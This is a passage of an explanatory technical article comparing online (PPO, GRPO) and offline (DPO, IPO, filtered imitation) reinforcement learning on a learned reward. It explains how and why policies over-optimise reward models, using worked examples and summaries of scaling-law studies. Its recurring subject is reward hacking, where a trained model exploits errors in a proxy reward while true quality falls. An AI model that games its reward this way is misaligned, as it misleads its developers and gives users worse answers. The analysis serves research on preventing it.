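# Online and offline reinforcement learning on a learned reward: higher scores versus resistance to overfitting

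## How a model is trained on a learned reward, online and offline

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for adjusting a language model so that people like its answers better. People compare pairs of answers, a second neural network (the reward model) learns to imitate their choices, and further training makes the language model more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath et al., 2024) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini were all trained with some version of RLHF.

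The reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement. Researchers call its score the proxy reward and the true quality it is meant to measure the gold reward. In experiments, the gold reward comes from human judges, a larger model or answers that a program can check. With enough training, the two rewards can diverge. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes a typical pattern in which the proxy reward keeps climbing while real usefulness rises, levels off and then falls. This is called over-optimisation, or overfitting the reward model. It differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples too closely and does worse on new ones. An over-optimised model may also score very well on new prompts, because the fault is in the reward model.

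There are two broad ways to run the last stage, online and offline. In online training, the language model writes new answers throughout the run, and the reward model scores them as they come. Offline training uses a dataset of answers that were all written before the run. A common view is that online training reaches higher scores and offline training overfits the reward model less. How true this is depends a good deal on what each method does in a single update, and on what "online" and "robust" mean.

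### From demonstrations to a reward model

The standard pipeline has three stages. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known example, OpenAI's InstructGPT. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, contractors from a team of 40 wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to reproduce them, using about 13,000 prompts. The result is a policy, the usual name for a language model seen as a probability distribution π(y|x) over answers y to a prompt x. This initial policy is also the reference policy, π_ref, and the later stages measure how far the model drifts from it.

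The second stage builds the reward model. Contractors ranked several outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking breaks up into pairs, so nine ranked answers yield 36 comparisons, each with a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l. To turn comparisons into scores, the team needs an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. It ties the chance that a person prefers one answer to the difference between two scores:

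p(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The reward model is often a copy of the supervised model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as likely as possible, which means minimising

L_RM = −E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))]

where E stands for the average over the dataset. Only differences enter this loss. Adding the same constant to every score for a given prompt leaves it unchanged, a small fact on which one of the offline methods below depends. It also matters where the answers came from. In the InstructGPT work most of the comparisons involved outputs of supervised policies, so the reward model had seen mainly that kind of text. Its scores for very different text are extrapolations.

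In the third stage the team trained the supervised policy against the finished reward model, on about 31,000 prompts without any human labels.

### The objective and its optimum

Nearly every method in this field aims at the same objective, expected reward minus a charge for drifting away from the reference policy:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y is sampled from π, and the KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own answers, measured in nats. If a policy drops answers that make up half of the reference policy's probability and keeps the rest in their old proportions, its divergence is log 2, or about 0.7 nats. At 10 nats, the same kind of narrowing leaves one answer in 22,000. The coefficient β sets how much each nat reduces the objective. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: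 it keeps the policy near the text on which the reward model is accurate, and it prevents a collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

The objective has an exact solution, which takes a few lines to find. Fix a prompt, drop x from the notation and divide by β. The objective becomes

J/β = Σ_y π(y) · [r(y)/β − log(π(y)/π_ref(y))] = Σ_y π(y) · log[π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / π(y)]

The numerator inside the last logarithm would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. So let Z be its sum over all answers, and define π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Substituting gives

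J/β = log Z − KL(π ‖ π_opt)

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions agree. The best policy is therefore π_opt itself, that is,

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The ideal policy is thus the reference policy with its probabilities reweighted. If the reference policy gives two answers equal probability and their rewards are 1 and 0, then with β = 1 the better answer gets 73% of the pair's probability, and with β = 0.1 it gets more than 99.99%. The exponential also applies to errors in the reward. If the reward model overrates an answer by 0.5, then at β = 0.1 the ideal policy gives that answer about 150 times the weight it should have relative to the others. Even a perfect optimiser would therefore reproduce the reward model's errors, whether it worked online or offline.

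What stops anyone from simply writing the optimum down is Z, a sum over every possible answer. Training algorithms are ways round that sum.

### One online update: PPO and GRPO

The classic online algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Ouyang and colleagues used. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a simplification of PPO introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), has become a common alternative. Both algorithms update the model through the same cycle of sampling, scoring and reinforcing.

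Take GRPO. The current policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, 64 of them in the DeepSeekMath run. The reward model scores each answer. The algorithm then converts scores into advantages by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

If four answers score 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, their advantages come to about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The update raises the probability of every token (roughly, every word or part of a word) in the first answer, lowers it for the fourth and leaves the middle two alone. More exactly, the algorithm averages the following quantity over all tokens and climbs its gradient:

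min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The ratio ρ is the token's probability under the policy being updated, divided by its probability under the slightly older copy that generated the answer. Clipping removes any incentive to move a token's probability by more than a fraction ε in the favoured direction based on one batch. It matters only when a team uses the same batch for several updates. The DeepSeekMath run used each batch for a single update, so ρ was 1 and clipping had no effect.

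PPO has the same clipped term but computes advantages using an additional network, the value model, which predicts the reward still to come from each point in an answer. The advantage reflects how far the outcome exceeded that prediction. PPO therefore keeps four models in memory (policy, reference policy, reward model and value model), while GRPO does not need the value model. PPO as used in RLHF subtracts the KL penalty, β · log(π/π_ref), from the reward at each token before computing advantages, whereas GRPO computes advantages from the raw scores and adds the penalty to the objective separately. *DeepSeekMath* describes the penalty in PPO as the standard defence against over-optimising the reward model. Some teams omit it when a program checks the answers and no learned reward is involved, as in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning with tools.

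In both algorithms, each policy update changes the outputs that the reward model scores next. If the reward model scores a quirk too highly, the update makes that quirk more common in the next batch.

### One offline update: DPO and IPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) dispenses with both the sampling and the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues reached it by reading the closed-form optimum backwards. If π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), then taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

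r(x, y) = β · log(π_opt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

The troublesome Z is still there, but it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Put the expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and the two copies of β · log Z(x) cancel. What remains is a probability of the human choice written entirely in quantities that a language model can compute. Replacing the unknown optimum by the policy in training, and fitting it to the recorded choices just as one would fit a reward model, gives the DPO loss:

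L_DPO = −E[log σ(β · log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β · log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))]

The implicit reward of an answer, β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), measures how much more or less likely the policy is to generate that answer than the reference model is.

One update takes a batch of stored pairs and computes the probability of each answer under the policy and under the reference policy. It then raises the probability of y_w relative to y_l. Each pair's update is weighted by σ(implicit reward of y_l − implicit reward of y_w), so pairs ranked in the wrong order get the most weight. At the start, all implicit rewards are zero and the weight is one half. By the time the preferred answer's implicit reward is 4 higher, the weight has dropped to 0.02. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the language model could degenerate. The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers'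 implicit rewards and does not directly constrain answers that appear in no pair.

With unlimited data that follow the Bradley–Terry model, DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens with real datasets. These usually hold one judgement per pair, so the observed preference is 100% to 0%, even if a larger panel would have split 80 to 20. The Bradley–Terry model can match a 100% preference only with an infinite reward gap. The DPO loss therefore keeps falling as the gap widens, and the best fit gives the rejected answer zero probability whatever the value of β. The KL penalty is still part of the objective but no longer has any effect.

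Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), sets the gap a finite target. Write h for log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)), the quantity inside the DPO loss without its β. The IPO loss is

L_IPO = E[(h − 1/(2τ))²]

where τ plays the part of β. With τ = 0.1 the target is 5 nats, which means that the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one grow about 150-fold from their starting point and should then stop. An IPO update widens gaps that fall short of the target and narrows those that overshoot.

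Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that in ordinary RLHF, the gaps between rewards never become infinite because teams regularise the reward model. The model therefore fits the data imperfectly, which keeps the final policy near the reference. DPO has no separate reward model and so loses this protection, which is at odds with the reputation of offline methods for resisting overfitting. The experiments used only three or four possible answers and no language model, so they demonstrate the mechanism but not how large the effect is in practice.

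### Three families of offline method

Offline training includes at least three families of methods, which do quite different things with a reward model. DPO and IPO belong to one of these families.

The simplest method is to imitate filtered samples. A model writes many answers, a scorer grades them, and the model is trained by supervised fine-tuning on those that score above a threshold. Bad answers are dropped from the data rather than penalized. *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) built a translation method around this step. In mathematics, the scorer may be a rule that checks the final answer.

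A second family of methods keeps the whole dataset and weights each answer. The loss is −E[w(x, y) · log π(y|x)], where the weight w grows with the reward, or with the advantage estimated by a value model fitted to the same data. If the answers come from π_ref and w = exp(r/β), the policy that minimises the loss is the closed-form solution π_opt. The practical problem is that a few answers carry nearly all the weight when β is small. Gulcehre and colleagues also tried similar losses inside ReST, including offline actor-critic and a version of V-MPO, which both use a learned value function.

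Direct alignment methods, such as DPO and IPO, train the policy on preference pairs and need no reward model during training. The drawback, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is that DPO can learn only from preference data, while PPO and its relatives accept any reward function, including a program that checks answers. A team can let a reward model or a rule pick the winner of each pair beforehand, but its mistakes then end up in the preference labels.

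| Method | Answers used in training | Role of a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, GRPO | Fresh, from the current policy | Scores every new answer (a rule can replace it) |
| Filtered imitation | Fixed set | Decides which answers to keep |
| Weighted learning | Fixed set | Sets the weight of each answer |
| DPO, IPO | Fixed set of pairs | None during training; the policy carries an implicit reward |

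The phrase "overfitting the reward model" is harder to apply to the last row, because a DPO run has no separate reward model to exploit. Lambert notes that direct alignment methods are still prone to over-optimisation. For these methods, over-optimisation has to mean that the policy keeps fitting the preference data better while the gold reward falls.

The source of the stored answers matters in all three families. Rafailov and colleagues intended DPO for pairs generated by the reference policy. When the pairs came from another, unknown model, they first fine-tuned on the preferred answers to make the reference policy resemble that model. A dataset provides evidence only about the kinds of answers it contains, and this range is called its coverage.

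### Two meanings of "online"

Papers use "online" in two senses. One concerns which model wrote the answers used for training. *DeepSeekMath* calls sampling online when the training data come from the current policy, and offline when they come from the initial supervised model. In this sense, the reward model can stay frozen throughout an online run, so that the run uses no human judgement made after it began.

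In the other sense, the distinction concerns when the judgements arrive. Rafailov and colleagues contrast theory in which "preference labels are given online" with learning from a fixed batch of labelled pairs. By that standard, PPO against a frozen reward model is an offline method, since all the human judgements were collected before the run started. Wang and colleagues describe how Anthropic, in research from 2022, collected fresh human feedback on its deployed models and retrained both reward models and policies roughly once a week, an approach called "iterated online RLHF". Ouyang and colleagues also describe collecting new comparisons on the current best policy, though these made up only a minority of their data. The judgements need not be human. An iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* continues to train the reward model on the policy's latest samples, mixed with 10% of older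 data, and the labels in that project come from checking answers against a rule.

From here on, "online" refers to fresh sampling alone, with or without a frozen reward model, and "label refresh" refers to new preference judgements on the current policy's answers. Fresh sampling trains the policy on the kind of text it now tends to write, but it does not correct a frozen reward model's errors about that text, which label refresh can do. Semi-online training is a mixed arrangement in which the answers come from a recent copy of the policy, renewed every few steps or rounds.

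The terms on-policy and off-policy overlap with online and offline but don't mean the same thing. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses on-policy and off-policy to distinguish answers written by the learner from answers written by another source, and notes that "offline" in the older reinforcement learning literature means a fixed dataset with no further interaction. For example, a dataset written by the reference policy is on-policy for the first DPO update and becomes increasingly off-policy as training changes the model, but the run is offline throughout.

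### The claim, and three meanings of "robust"

In the introduction to their 2023 paper on ReST, Gulcehre and colleagues wrote that online methods are prone to reward hacking, meaning the exploitation of flaws in the reward. Offline methods, they wrote, learn from a fixed dataset and are therefore "more computationally efficient and less prone to reward hacking", but the quality of the policy depends on the quality of the data. They gave no experiment or citation for the claim about offline methods, which they inferred from the fixed dataset. The inference is reasonable, but whether it holds depends on how one reads "less prone", which has at least three possible meanings.

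One measure of resistance to overfitting is the gap between proxy and gold reward at the end of training, but a run with a smaller gap can produce a worse model. Suppose that, on a common scale, an online run finishes with a proxy reward of 10 and a gold reward of 6, while an offline run finishes with 5 and 4. The offline run has the smaller gap, 1 against 4, but also the lower gold reward. By this measure, a policy that has hardly trained looks very robust. A small gap is still useful to a team that must rely on its reward model's scores, for instance when it has no other way to monitor a run. For direct alignment, an outside reward model has to supply the proxy score for both runs, because the implicit reward is not on the same scale as a separate reward model's output.

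Another way to compare methods is by gold reward at equal KL divergence from the starting policy. Methods differ widely in how far they move the policy. Lambert notes, for example, that PPO uses far more KL than drawing several answers and keeping the best-scoring one. If the offline run in the example moved 5 nats and the online run moved 50, a fair comparison uses the online policy at the point where it had also moved 5. This distinguishes a method that gains more gold reward for the same drift from one that has only drifted less. It also works for every method in the table, since it needs only the policy's probabilities and a gold measurement.

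Resistance to overfitting can also mean that the gold reward falls slowly if training runs past its peak. An offline run that continues goes over the same pairs again, while an online run keeps producing text that the reward model has never scored. A method might peak lower but decline slowly, which would suit a team that cannot measure gold reward often enough to stop at the peak. Rates of decline per training step are hard to compare across methods, though, because a step of DPO and a step of PPO can move the policy by very different amounts, and the learning rate affects both amounts.

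## How online training raises the score and then overfits the reward model

At the start of an online run, the policy writes text similar to what people compared to build the reward model. Its text becomes less similar as the policy changes. This shift produces much of the gain from online training, and it also causes over-optimisation.

### How each update moves the search

An idealised update multiplies the probability of every answer y by exp(η · r(y)), where η is a small step size, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. After t updates, the policy is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(tη · r(y)), which is the optimum of the KL-penalised objective with β = 1/(tη). Training for longer is therefore equivalent to lowering β. With η = 0.1, ten updates correspond to β = 1 and twenty to β = 0.5.

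PPO and GRPO approximate this update from samples. If the policy gives an answer 1% of the time, a GRPO group of 64 has a 47% chance of containing it at least once. If the answer scores well and its probability rises to 5%, that chance rises to 96%, and almost every visit to the prompt pushes the policy further towards it. Language models also generalise, so an update that favours one answer makes similar answers more likely, including some that the reference policy would almost never have written. A few of these appear in the next batch, and the updates then favour the ones that score best. After many rounds, the policy may write text that would not have appeared in any practical number of samples from the reference policy.

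Errors in the reward spread in the same way. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mostly harmless case in ChatGPT. OpenAI trained an optional "Nerdy" personality with a reward signal meant to encourage playful language. In 76.2% of the datasets the company later audited, this signal tended to score outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above outputs for the same problem without them. Mentions of the creatures grew during training, and by nearly the same proportion on prompts that did not ask for the personality. Reinforcement learning was only part of the cause, because some of the outputs mentioning the creatures also ended up in the data for later supervised fine-tuning.

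Collecting more comparisons of the initial policy's answers may not solve the problem. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers a reward model that cannot represent human preferences exactly. Training finds the model's best approximation for the initial policy's answers. Once the policy has changed, a different approximation would fit better, and even unlimited data from the initial policy would not correct the old one. Statisticians call this covariate shift under misspecification. A more flexible reward model would be less affected, but it would still have to extrapolate to answers missing from the data.

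### An example with four answers

Suppose that a prompt has only four possible answers. The reference policy gives A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.19 and 0.01. Their proxy rewards are 0, 1, 2 and 5, and their gold rewards are 0, 1, 2 and −3. The reward model is right about A, B and C, but no one labelled D, so its score is an extrapolation. Perhaps longer answers were usually better in the labelled data, and D is very long. Real reward models have such biases. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) tested a reward model on edits that improved a summary by making it shorter. The model preferred the edited version 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for human judges.

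When two of the reference policy's answers differ, this reward model ranks them correctly 97% of the time. The table shows what happens as β decreases and the policy moves to the optimum for each value.

| Policy | A | B | C | D | Mean proxy reward | Mean gold reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 30% | 19% | 1% | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0 |
| β = 3 | 37% | 31% | 28% | 4% | 1.06 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
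| β = 1 | 12% | 19% | 33% | 35% | 2.63 | −0.20 | 1.19 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.9% | 4% | 94% | 4.82 | −2.73 | 4.18 |

At β = 3 the policy mostly shifts from A to C, and both rewards rise. The gold reward is then close to the highest that any β can give here. At β = 1 the policy gives D more often than any other answer, and the gold reward is below its starting value. At β = 0.5 the proxy reward is nearly at its maximum of 5, but the gold reward is very low. The reward model has not changed, but it would rank two differing samples from this policy incorrectly 99% of the time.

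The turning point has an exact description. Write λ for 1/β and differentiate the mean gold reward g of the policy π ∝ π_ref · exp(λr):

dE[g]/dλ = E[g · r] − E[g] · E[r]

The right-hand side is the covariance of the gold and proxy rewards over the policy's current answers. The gold reward rises as long as the two rewards are positively correlated on those answers, and their correlation on older text is irrelevant. In the example, the correlation is 0.58 under the reference policy and −0.81 at β = 1. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example with three answers, in which the reward at first correlates positively with true quality, but optimisation then favours a bad answer that started at 2% probability.

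Now suppose D is excellent, with a gold reward of 5. The gold column then matches the proxy column, and at β = 0.5 the policy averages a gold reward of 4.82. No policy restricted to A, B and C could average more than 2. A stored set of 60 answers from the reference policy would lack D slightly more than half the time, but an online run keeps drawing new samples until D appears, then makes D more likely. In a group with one D and 63 typical answers, GRPO gives D an advantage of about 4.5, compared with 1.3 for C.

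The training run is the same in both versions of the example because the updates use only the proxy reward. No one has made the judgement that would show whether D is a discovery or an error. A team that wants the gains of online search has to either accept some risk of such errors or collect new judgements.

### Measuring the rise and fall

"Learning to summarize from human feedback" (2020) includes an early measurement of over-optimisation with human judges. The researchers used PPO to train several policies against one reward model, with progressively weaker KL penalties, and asked labellers to compare the results with reference summaries of Reddit posts. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but with further optimisation human preference fell short of the reward model's predictions, and eventually the two were anti-correlated. Optimising ROUGE, an older metric that counts word overlap,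 caused the same problem, but quality peaked sooner and at a lower level than with the learned reward.

Tracing the curve in detail takes more human judgements than most teams can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a large reward model in place of human judges. This gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They kept back 10% for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy with PPO, without a KL penalty in most runs, and recorded the gold and proxy scores during training. They also tried best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the unchanged policy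 and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

In both cases the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. With d = √KL, and with scores shifted so that the initial policy averages zero, two short formulas fitted the gold score well:

- PPO: R = d · (a − b · log d)
- Best-of-n: R = d · (a − b · d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, a describes how much real improvement optimizing the proxy brings at first, and b describes how quickly the proxy's errors offset that improvement.

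Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then found that it predicted results up to n = 60,000. They chose the PPO formula after trying several forms, and it fitted better than the alternatives with a finite slope at d = 0. Its own slope there is infinite, so it cannot be right near the start of training. It is best regarded as a good description of the middle and late parts of a run.

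### Where the peak falls

The PPO formula gives the peak directly. Setting its derivative to zero gives

a − b · log d − b = 0, so d* = exp(a/b − 1)

With the illustrative values a = 1 and b = 0.4, d* = exp(1.5) ≈ 4.5. The gold score then peaks at b · d* ≈ 1.8, at a KL divergence of about 20 nats.

The peak's position is very sensitive to b, because b appears in an exponent. If b falls from 0.4 to 0.35, the peak moves from 20 to 41 nats, and the gold score at the peak rises from 1.8 to 2.2. If b rises to 0.5, the peak moves to 7 nats. A KL limit that worked with one reward model may therefore be far too loose or too tight for another.

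The shape of the curve around its peak, on the other hand, does not depend on a or b. Let u = d/d* be the distance travelled as a fraction of the distance to the peak. Substituting into the formula gives

R/R* = u · (1 − log u)

At half the peak's KL divergence the policy already has 95% of the maximum gain, and at twice the peak's divergence it still has 92%, so stopping somewhat early or late loses little. The gain returns to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's divergence. In runs without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. By this rule, training for 40% too many steps would lose about 7% of the maximum gain, and training 2.7 times as long as the best run would lose all of it.

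### What moves the peak

Larger reward models gave higher peaks. In the PPO runs, the value of *a* was almost the same for every proxy, while *b* fell smoothly as the reward model grew. More preference data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size performed close to chance. Repeating the same data did not make up for the shortage. Validation loss was 0.684 after four passes over 2,000 comparisons and 0.655 after one pass over 8,000, where guessing gives 0.693.

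Gao and colleagues also compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, using the same reward model. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold was almost the same. This was somewhat surprising, because a larger policy might be expected to find the reward model's flaws sooner. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both models are tiny by 2026 standards. The researchers warned that their curves might not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward model, which theirs could not.

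Their analysis of causes explains why the gold score falls at all. It uses Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose first that the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then also selects for lucky noise, and the expected gold gain is a fixed share of the proxy gain:

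gold gain = proxy gain · Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

If the variances are equal, half of the apparent improvement is real. This widens the gap between the two scores but never lowers the gold score. The gold score falls only if the errors are worse on high-scoring answers than on ordinary ones. This happens, for example, when a reward model has learned that longer is better and the policy's answers become longer than any in the data. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to such errors far from the training data. In the four-answer example, D is an error of this sort.

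In these experiments, a stronger KL penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence but didn't change the gold score at any given divergence, so it acted like early stopping. It even widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores, because it raised the proxy score at a given divergence. By contrast, Lambert says that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL distance, though it may require more training steps. The experiments are more specific evidence, but they cover one setting with mostly default PPO hyperparameters, and Gao and colleagues say this result may be particularly sensitive to those choices. PPO's clipping also somewhat restrained the policy in their runs without a penalty.

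### Best-of-n and the price of a nat

Best-of-n sampling trains nothing, which makes it a useful yardstick. Researchers usually compute its KL divergence as

KL ≈ log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives 1.8 nats for n = 16, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the formula, which earlier papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the bound to other measures of divergence. The formula is accurate when every answer is rare, as with long texts, but can be far too high when there are few possible answers. With two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.7 nats, however large n is.

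Beirami and colleagues also give the exact probabilities for best-of-n, which we can apply to the four answers above. Best-of-16 returns D whenever at least one of the 16 samples is D, which happens 15% of the time. The mean proxy reward is 2.42, the mean gold reward is 1.23, and the KL divergence is 1.54 nats. The tilted policy with β = 1 had a similar proxy reward, 2.63, but a gold reward of −0.20. Tilting gives D more weight the larger its lead, whereas best-of-n uses only the ranking of the answers, so a lead of 3 points has the same effect as a lead of 0.3. Best-of-n also can't make any answer more than n times as likely as before. It still overfits eventually. With n = 64, it returns D 47% of the time, and the mean gold reward is −0.37.

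In one case from the experiments, the prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the highest-scoring answer was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With n = 30,000, it was a description of a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Results for single prompts are noisy, but the pothole's score illustrates that the gold model is an imperfect judge too. Gao and colleagues measured the gap between the small proxy model and the large gold model, not the additional gap between the gold model and what people want.

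In the comparison, PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement and for the same amount of over-optimisation. The methods looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score instead. PPO had a larger gap between proxy and gold scores at first, but its gold score peaked higher. This differs from the four-answer example, where a single extreme error favours best-of-n.

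These results complicate any comparison of methods at equal KL divergence. A policy can move several nats from the reference policy by changing its punctuation or favourite openings, without affecting either reward. A method that makes many such changes will show less gold reward per nat, and also less over-optimisation per nat, than one that makes few. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor measure of how hard two different methods have optimised. Comparing methods at equal KL divergence still shows what each gains for a given drift, which matters to a team that wants to preserve the reference policy's other abilities.

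### The same pattern in later training runs

More recent work with larger models and different rewards shows the same pattern. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO. Their reward came from a training judge, an inexpensive language model that checked each answer against a list of criteria written for the prompt. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a much stronger judge graded the policy on a separate benchmark. For the 8B model on medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600. The training judge's score rose to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell much further, from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

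The stronger judge is also a model and has its own biases. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias would shift the judge's whole curve, so it could not make that curve fall while the other rises. They acknowledge that errors that change with the policy could do this. However, the policy's answers became less varied and more like templates late in training, which fits the simpler explanation of overfitting. With the same model and algorithm, the score fell from its peak by a few points on one set of questions and by more than 20 on the other.

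At a much larger scale, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company DeepSeek limited learned rewards while training a reasoning model. In a reinforcement learning stage of 1,700 steps, the team used preference-based rewards only in the last 400, because longer use might lead to reward hacking. In one run with the reward model for helpfulness, the reward rose while the trained model's results on Codeforces, a programming contest site, got worse. This failure differs slightly from the ones above, since the reward model was never meant to measure programming ability. By contrast, the team trained a related model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for more than 8,000 steps on reasoning problems with rewards from fixed rules. How long an online run stays useful depends heavily on how reliable its reward is.

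### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but they could not fit its effect as neatly as the effect of reward-model size. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) gives a law in which the gain in gold reward grows in proportion to √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL budget. The smaller of log M and K limits the gain.

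Both limits have short derivations in a simplified model, where the gold rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. For the KL budget, a standard inequality bounds the mean of any quantity f under the new policy by K plus the logarithm of the mean of exp(f) under the old one. Taking f to be t times the gold reward's excess over its average gives

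gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

for every positive t. The best choice, t = √(2K)/σ, turns this into σ · √(2K). For the data, M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and carry no information about any others. Even a perfect ranking of N such answers would only allow a team to pick the best, which exceeds the average by at most about σ · √(2 log N). If only a fraction p of the compared answers is relevant to a given prompt, N is about 2pM. Together,

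gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

In practice, the KL budget should grow like log(pM). Since log 10 ≈ 2.3, ten times as much preference data supports about 2.3 more nats. If p = 1, for example, 10,000 comparisons correspond to roughly 9.2 nats and 100,000 to 11.5, and the largest possible gain grows by only about 12%. The amount of optimisation that the data supports therefore grows slowly as more data of the same kind is added.

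The law gives the scaling but not the constant. Aouad and colleagues prove that a gain of the same form is achievable, but their guarantee contains log(p√(2M)), which grows half as fast as log M. No one knows p for a real dataset either, so a team cannot calculate its budget from the formula. The theoretical model also leaves out the fall that Gao and colleagues measured. The reward model in its proof assigns each answer the average gold reward that the data imply, so an answer that no one compared gets an ordinary score, and D could never have scored 5. Neural networks can give such answers more extreme scores, so a budget beyond what the data support can do harm as well as being wasted.

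The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Each prompt had 300 comparisons, so more data always meant more prompts. For each proxy, Aouad and colleagues recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. For the 0.6B proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation (R²), against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. Plain log M fit almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better than √log M when the labels were noisy. For the two larger proxies, √log M was more clearly the best fit, at 98.9% and 97.2%. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that returns to data diminish very quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact square root.

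Aouad and colleagues did no online training. They tested only best-of-n and exponential tilting, which reweights a fixed pool of samples from the reference policy, and they leave policy training and human preferences to future work. PPO uses KL divergence much less efficiently than either method, so one cannot simply add the extra 2.3 nats to the KL limit of a PPO run. An online run can also reach answers that would not appear among 8,192 samples from the reference policy, and the reward model may make larger errors on those answers.

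## How a fixed dataset limits overfitting, and where the limit fails

Offline training never uses the reward model to score answers outside its dataset, so it cannot search for answers that the model scores too highly, as PPO does. The policy can still drift toward answers outside the dataset, depending on the loss. Imitating good answers mostly keeps the policy close to the data. Learning from preference pairs may not, because the loss is computed only on answers that appear in the pairs.

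### Copying the best stored answers

Suppose a team draws 60 answers from the reference policy in the four-answer example, and none of them is D. The team discards every answer with a proxy reward of 1 or less and trains the policy to imitate the rest. Only copies of C remain, so the policy's proxy and gold rewards both end at 2. The online policy at β = 0.5 had a proxy reward of 4.82 but a gold reward of −2.73. The cap depends only on which answers are in the data, so it excludes good answers missing from the data as well as bad ones.

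A filter also limits how far the policy can amplify an error that *is* in the data. If a fraction p of the reference policy's answers pass the filter, a perfect imitator of those answers has

π(y) = π_ref(y)/p

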